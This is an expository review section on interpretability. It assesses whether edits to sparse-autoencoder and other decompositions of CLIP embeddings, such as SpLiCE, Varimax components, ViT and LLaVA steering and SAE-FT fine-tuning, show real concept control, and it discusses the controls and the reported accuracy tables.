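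### What a convincing test compares

An edited reconstruction should be compared with an unedited one, because reconstructing an embedding can do more damage than the edit. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used a CLIP model that classified images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 56.6% accuracy. Replacing the embeddings with an autoencoder's reconstructions lowered accuracy to 36% or less, even with no latents edited.

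A test also needs a control, which is an equally large change unrelated to the concept. Random directions are a weak control because in 512 dimensions their cosine with any text vector is typically only about 0.04. A stricter control is to remove other components from the same dictionary that are about as active as the one being tested.

Finally, researchers need to test concepts that the edit should not affect. If deleting "glasses" makes a classifier worse at recognising hats and beards as well as glasses, the edit has damaged the embedding in general.

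### Amplifying every active latent

Chatzoudis and colleagues' own method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), shows how an edit can help without any component tracking a concept. It multiplies all the active latents of an image by the same factor, decodes the change and adds it to the original embedding x. They prove that the result is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x-b) + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

where α is the strength of the edit, b is close to the average embedding and ε is the reconstruction error. Apart from that error, VS2 moves each image away from the average image. Any accurate dictionary would produce the same edit, including one whose latents each mix ten concepts, and so would subtracting the average without a dictionary.

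When the edit is applied to a final embedding, the zero-shot score of a class with text vector t becomes (1 + α) x·t − α b·t. The edit therefore subtracts a fixed amount from each class's score, and the amount is larger for classes that match the average image. This can correct a bias towards some class names, but it uses no information about individual concepts.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested a selective version, VS2++. It finds an image's nearest neighbours, sorts them by whether they share the image's predicted class, and moves the embedding along the difference between the two groups' average latents. They gave it the neighbours' true labels to see the most that selection could achieve. The "CLIP steering" comparison in the table evidently does the same with ordinary embeddings. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

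| Embedding | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| VS2 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| CLIP steering, true labels | 81.9 | 56.4 | 80.4 |
| VS2++, true labels | 82.0 | 58.8 | 73.3 |

They conclude that the latents that matter most for reconstruction are not necessarily the ones that matter for the task. That fits the large gap between VS2 and VS2++. But most of the gain seems to come from the neighbours' labels, because CLIP steering, which uses no latents, does about as well as VS2++ on CIFAR-100 and much better on Tiny-ImageNet.

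### Deleting words from a SpLiCE code

SpLiCE was an early example of using a decomposition to reveal a *spurious correlation*, a link between two concepts that holds in one dataset but not in general. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the codes of the "woman" and "man" classes in CIFAR-100. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for women, while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed bikinis, underwear or partial undress.

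Inspecting the images confirms that they contain what the words describe. This matters because a strong coefficient can also come from a bias in CLIP, as "doll" probably did for the kimono pictures. However, Bhalla and colleagues give no matching count for men. They also did not delete the swimwear component, so this case is evidence only about detecting the concept, not about controlling it.

One experiment removed components from the embeddings of CelebA portraits by setting the amounts of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. It then measured how well CLIP's text vectors, or a linear probe trained on the sparse codes, could recognise glasses and gender.

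| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE without glasses | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe, glasses removed | 0.85 | 0.59 |

This design includes two of the controls. The second row shows the loss from reconstruction alone, and the gender column checks an unrelated concept. Accuracy fell by 19 points for glasses and only one for gender, so the deletion was fairly selective. With the probe, accuracy for gender fell by four points. The experiment doesn't test the deletion of other, equally strong words, and gender is a single, easy check. Accuracy might have fallen more for hats or beards, which also concern the face. If half the portraits showed glasses, an accuracy of 0.69 would still be above chance, so some of the information would have survived, perhaps under other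 words.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds, whose training images mostly pair land birds with land backgrounds. The imbalance appeared in the SpLiCE codes of the training images, where the average amount of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. In the test images, the two averages were about equal. Removing "bamboo", "rainforest", "hiking" and all entries containing the word "forest" raised a probe's accuracy on water birds on land from 48% to 60%, while its accuracy on land birds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. Again, they compared the edit with an unedited SpLiCE code but not with the removal of other words.

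### Removing background components

Zhao and colleagues used their Varimax components for the same purpose. They split the embeddings of Waterbirds images into 50 components and ranked text descriptions such as "a landbird with a water background" along each one. If a component's top descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they treated it as a background component and set its amount to zero. The method requires no labels on individual images, but someone has to know beforehand that the background is the problem.

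The table gives *worst-group accuracy* in percent. This is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

| Embedding | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group | iWildCam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 / 38.1 | 81.2 / 74.2 | 6.2 |
| Rebuilt from all components | 85.5 / 39.0 | 78.1 / 74.9 | 3.8 |
| Unwanted components removed | 89.6 / 60.7 | 82.6 / 75.1 | 18.8 |

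The paper's headline figure, a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy, is the Waterbirds result in percentage points; the relative increase is 59%. Reconstruction alone accounts for about one of those points, and the removal added the other 21.7.

The other two datasets give weaker support. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the unwanted attribute is eyeglasses, removal raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points over the reconstruction. iWildCam contains pictures of 182 kinds of animal from automatic cameras, and the unwanted attribute is the location. Accuracy tripled, but the classifier recognised an average of only 0.6% of each animal's images. A classifier that gave every image the same label would average 1/182, or about 0.55%. Accuracy may therefore have risen because the classifier chose a common label more often, rather than because it recognised more kinds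 of animal.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare these results with removing the same number of other components. Even with that control, an improvement would not show that the removed components represent only backgrounds. Suppose a positive score means "water bird", the bird contributes +1 or −1, and the background contributes +1.5 or −1.5. When the two conflict, the background determines the sign and the classification is wrong. Removing a component that contains all of the background's contribution and half of the bird's would leave a score of +0.5 or −0.5, which classifies every bird correctly.

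| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Water bird on land | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Land bird on water | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| Land bird on land | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, even though the component mixes birds with backgrounds. Detecting the mixture would require measuring how well the bird can still be recognised on neutral backgrounds, or looking at the size of the scores as well as the labels.

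Trager and colleagues achieved a similar gain on Waterbirds without editing image embeddings, by averaging caption embeddings over backgrounds. Removing components gives a useful gain, but this is only modest evidence that the components separate what a person would call background from what they would call a bird.

### Steering inside the image encoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, changed CLIP's representation of an image partway through processing. CLIP's *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and updates a vector for each patch layer by layer. The researchers trained autoencoders on these vectors, set one latent to a fixed value in every patch, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compared the final embedding with several thousand words and recorded how each word's probability changed.

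The *steerability* score is the sum of the squares of these changes. A latent that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words scores 1/n. With a threshold of 0.10, a latent counts as steerable if it concentrates the probability on roughly ten words or fewer.

In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of latents typically passed. In a sample of 12,000 latents from layer 11, 1,322 passed, and about 100 shifted all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon" for the dragon latent. Many others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these latents may not influence CLIP's output, may work only in combination with others, or may represent something missing from the word list, so a low score is weak evidence that a latent doesn't track a concept.

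A high score doesn't guarantee a single concept either. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the score counts words regardless of meaning, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. They also set latents to a strength of 150, beyond which nothing changed, and note that such edits may push the network outside its normal range. The test therefore shows a latent's effect at an extreme strength, which may differ from its effect at its usual strength.

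For comparison, they steered the network's own neurons. A quarter of the latents in layer 11 reached about 550 of 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. The autoencoder has many more latents than the layer has neurons, and the share of steerable units was similar in both. The larger vocabulary is therefore useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a typical latent is cleaner than a typical neuron. A comparison with the same number of random directions would show how much of the larger vocabulary comes from the autoencoder's training.

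Joseph and colleagues also improved classification by suppressing latents for blond hair when recognising gender in CelebA, latents for backgrounds in Waterbirds, and latents that respond to written text, which can mislead CLIP as the "iPad" label on the apple did. Suppressing the text latents made CLIP more accurate on images with misleading text than earlier defences did, and edits in the middle layers worked best.

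The success with written words shows that the suppressed latents contain much of what misleads CLIP, but they may contain other information too. Materzyńska and colleagues' projection also protected against misleading words, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about six points. Any such defence therefore needs to be tested for accuracy on images without added words.

### Changing a language model's answers

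*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests control through a different kind of output, the text that LLaVA generates. LLaVA is a language model that receives an image as a series of vectors from CLIP's encoder. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder after layer 22 of CLIP, set one latent to a chosen value α for every vector, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model.

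Given a white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA first wrote about love and whiteness. As α increased for a latent that responds to pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only them. Negative values had the opposite effect: LLaVA first described a laptop as a computer monitor and then left it out. It still mentioned the pencil holder beside the laptop, which is an informal check on an unrelated object. A negative value goes further than removing the latent, which is normally zero or positive. Setting the latent to zero would show what it contributes to an ordinary image.

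In a larger test, they set α to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what an image shows in one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that activate the latent most strongly.

| Input | Latents steered | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Correct pairs of image and class name averaged 0.283 on the same measure, and random pairs averaged 0.185. Steering therefore raised the similarity by about half that difference.

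Pach and colleagues report no test with random changes or with reconstruction alone, but their design makes these controls less necessary. Each latent has its own set of images, so a general disturbance could hardly push the answers towards the right set for hundreds of latents. The result is good evidence that many latents shift the output towards the images that activate them most strongly.

It doesn't show how precise that influence is. The averages don't show how many latents worked, and a one-word answer can't show what else changed. If a latent responded to both parrots and pencils, the answer "parrot" would still match half of its top images. All 1,000 latents in the first test also belong to the smallest of the autoencoder's nested dictionaries, so they provide little evidence about rarer latents.

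### Changing generated images

An image generator makes the effects of an edit visible. Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance*, used IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets the generator Stable Diffusion take a linearly transformed CLIP embedding as its input. They assume that the coordinates of this transformed space are partly disentangled. To transfer what two reference images A and B have in common to a source image, they look for coordinates in which the references differ by less than a threshold θ:

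$$v_i=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(v_{A,i}+v_{B,i}) & \text{if } |v_{A,i}-v_{B,i}|<\theta\\ v_{\text{source},i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Using two pictures of the sea as references turned an astronaut into a scuba diver. The reverse operation transfers what reference A has and reference B lacks. When A was a flying eagle and B a perched one, both white, it made a penguin fly without changing the penguin's colours.

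In a user study, participants saw the source, the result and four pairs of references, and guessed which pair had produced the result. Makino and colleagues included images generated from the source alone, because participants would tend to guess a pair that the source already resembled. They report that participants recognised the intended features accurately.

These results show that the edits work, but they are weak evidence that the coordinates are disentangled. Suppose one coordinate stood for "elephant" and another for "dinosaur". The source, an elephant, would be (1, 0), and the two reference pictures of dinosaurs would both be (0, 1). Because the references agree in both coordinates, the method would copy both and return (0, 1), a dinosaur with no elephant features. In the paper's example, the result was still an elephant, with a slimmer body and smaller ears. Information about the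 elephant must therefore also have been in coordinates where the two dinosaur pictures differed. Rotating the space at random before choosing the coordinates would show whether the original axes matter.

### Limiting changes during fine-tuning

In 2026, researchers also used latents to restrict how a model changes. Training CLIP further on a labelled dataset, known as *fine-tuning*, raises accuracy on that dataset but often lowers it on images of a different kind. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this with a method called SAE-FT. They train an autoencoder on the original model and freeze it. Let Δr be the change in an image's embedding during fine-tuning, Δs the change in its latents, and W the matrix of latent directions. Besides the usual classification loss, training then minimises

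$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r-W\Delta s\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|$$

where p is the number of latents, s_k is the new activation of latent k and s_k⁰ its original one. The first term requires the latents to account for the change in the embedding. The second penalises latents that were inactive for this image before fine-tuning. The model can still strengthen or weaken the latents that were already active.

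Three of the comparison methods limit changes to the embedding without using latents: L1 and L2 penalise the size of the change, and PCA restricts it to a fixed set of directions. The second column averages results on four harder variants of ImageNet, such as sketches. The last column gives the F1 score, averaged over animals, on iWildCam images that differ from the training data.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | Four variants | iWildCam |
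|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 |
| L1 | 82.8 | 64.3 | – |
| PCA | 82.6 | 64.5 | – |
| L2 | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties marginal. On ImageNet, nearly all of the benefit comes from limiting the change, and using latents to do so adds little. SAE-FT's advantage is larger on iWildCam, but its score there had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. On a set of satellite images, SAE-FT and L2 scored the same.

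SAE-FT also kept 78% of the original latents active, compared with 67% for L2. The penalty directly discourages new latents, so this result shows that the penalty worked, not that the latents stand for concepts. Fine-tuning with a dictionary of random directions would be a closer control for testing whether they do.

In one example, the original model classified a pirate ship as a schooner. The strongest latent was for schooners and the second strongest was for pirate ships. After fine-tuning, the two switched places and the model classified the image correctly. Reweighting these two concepts may have corrected the error, but the strengths of many other latents also changed. Swapping only the strengths of the schooner and pirate ship latents in the original embedding would test whether they were responsible for the correction.
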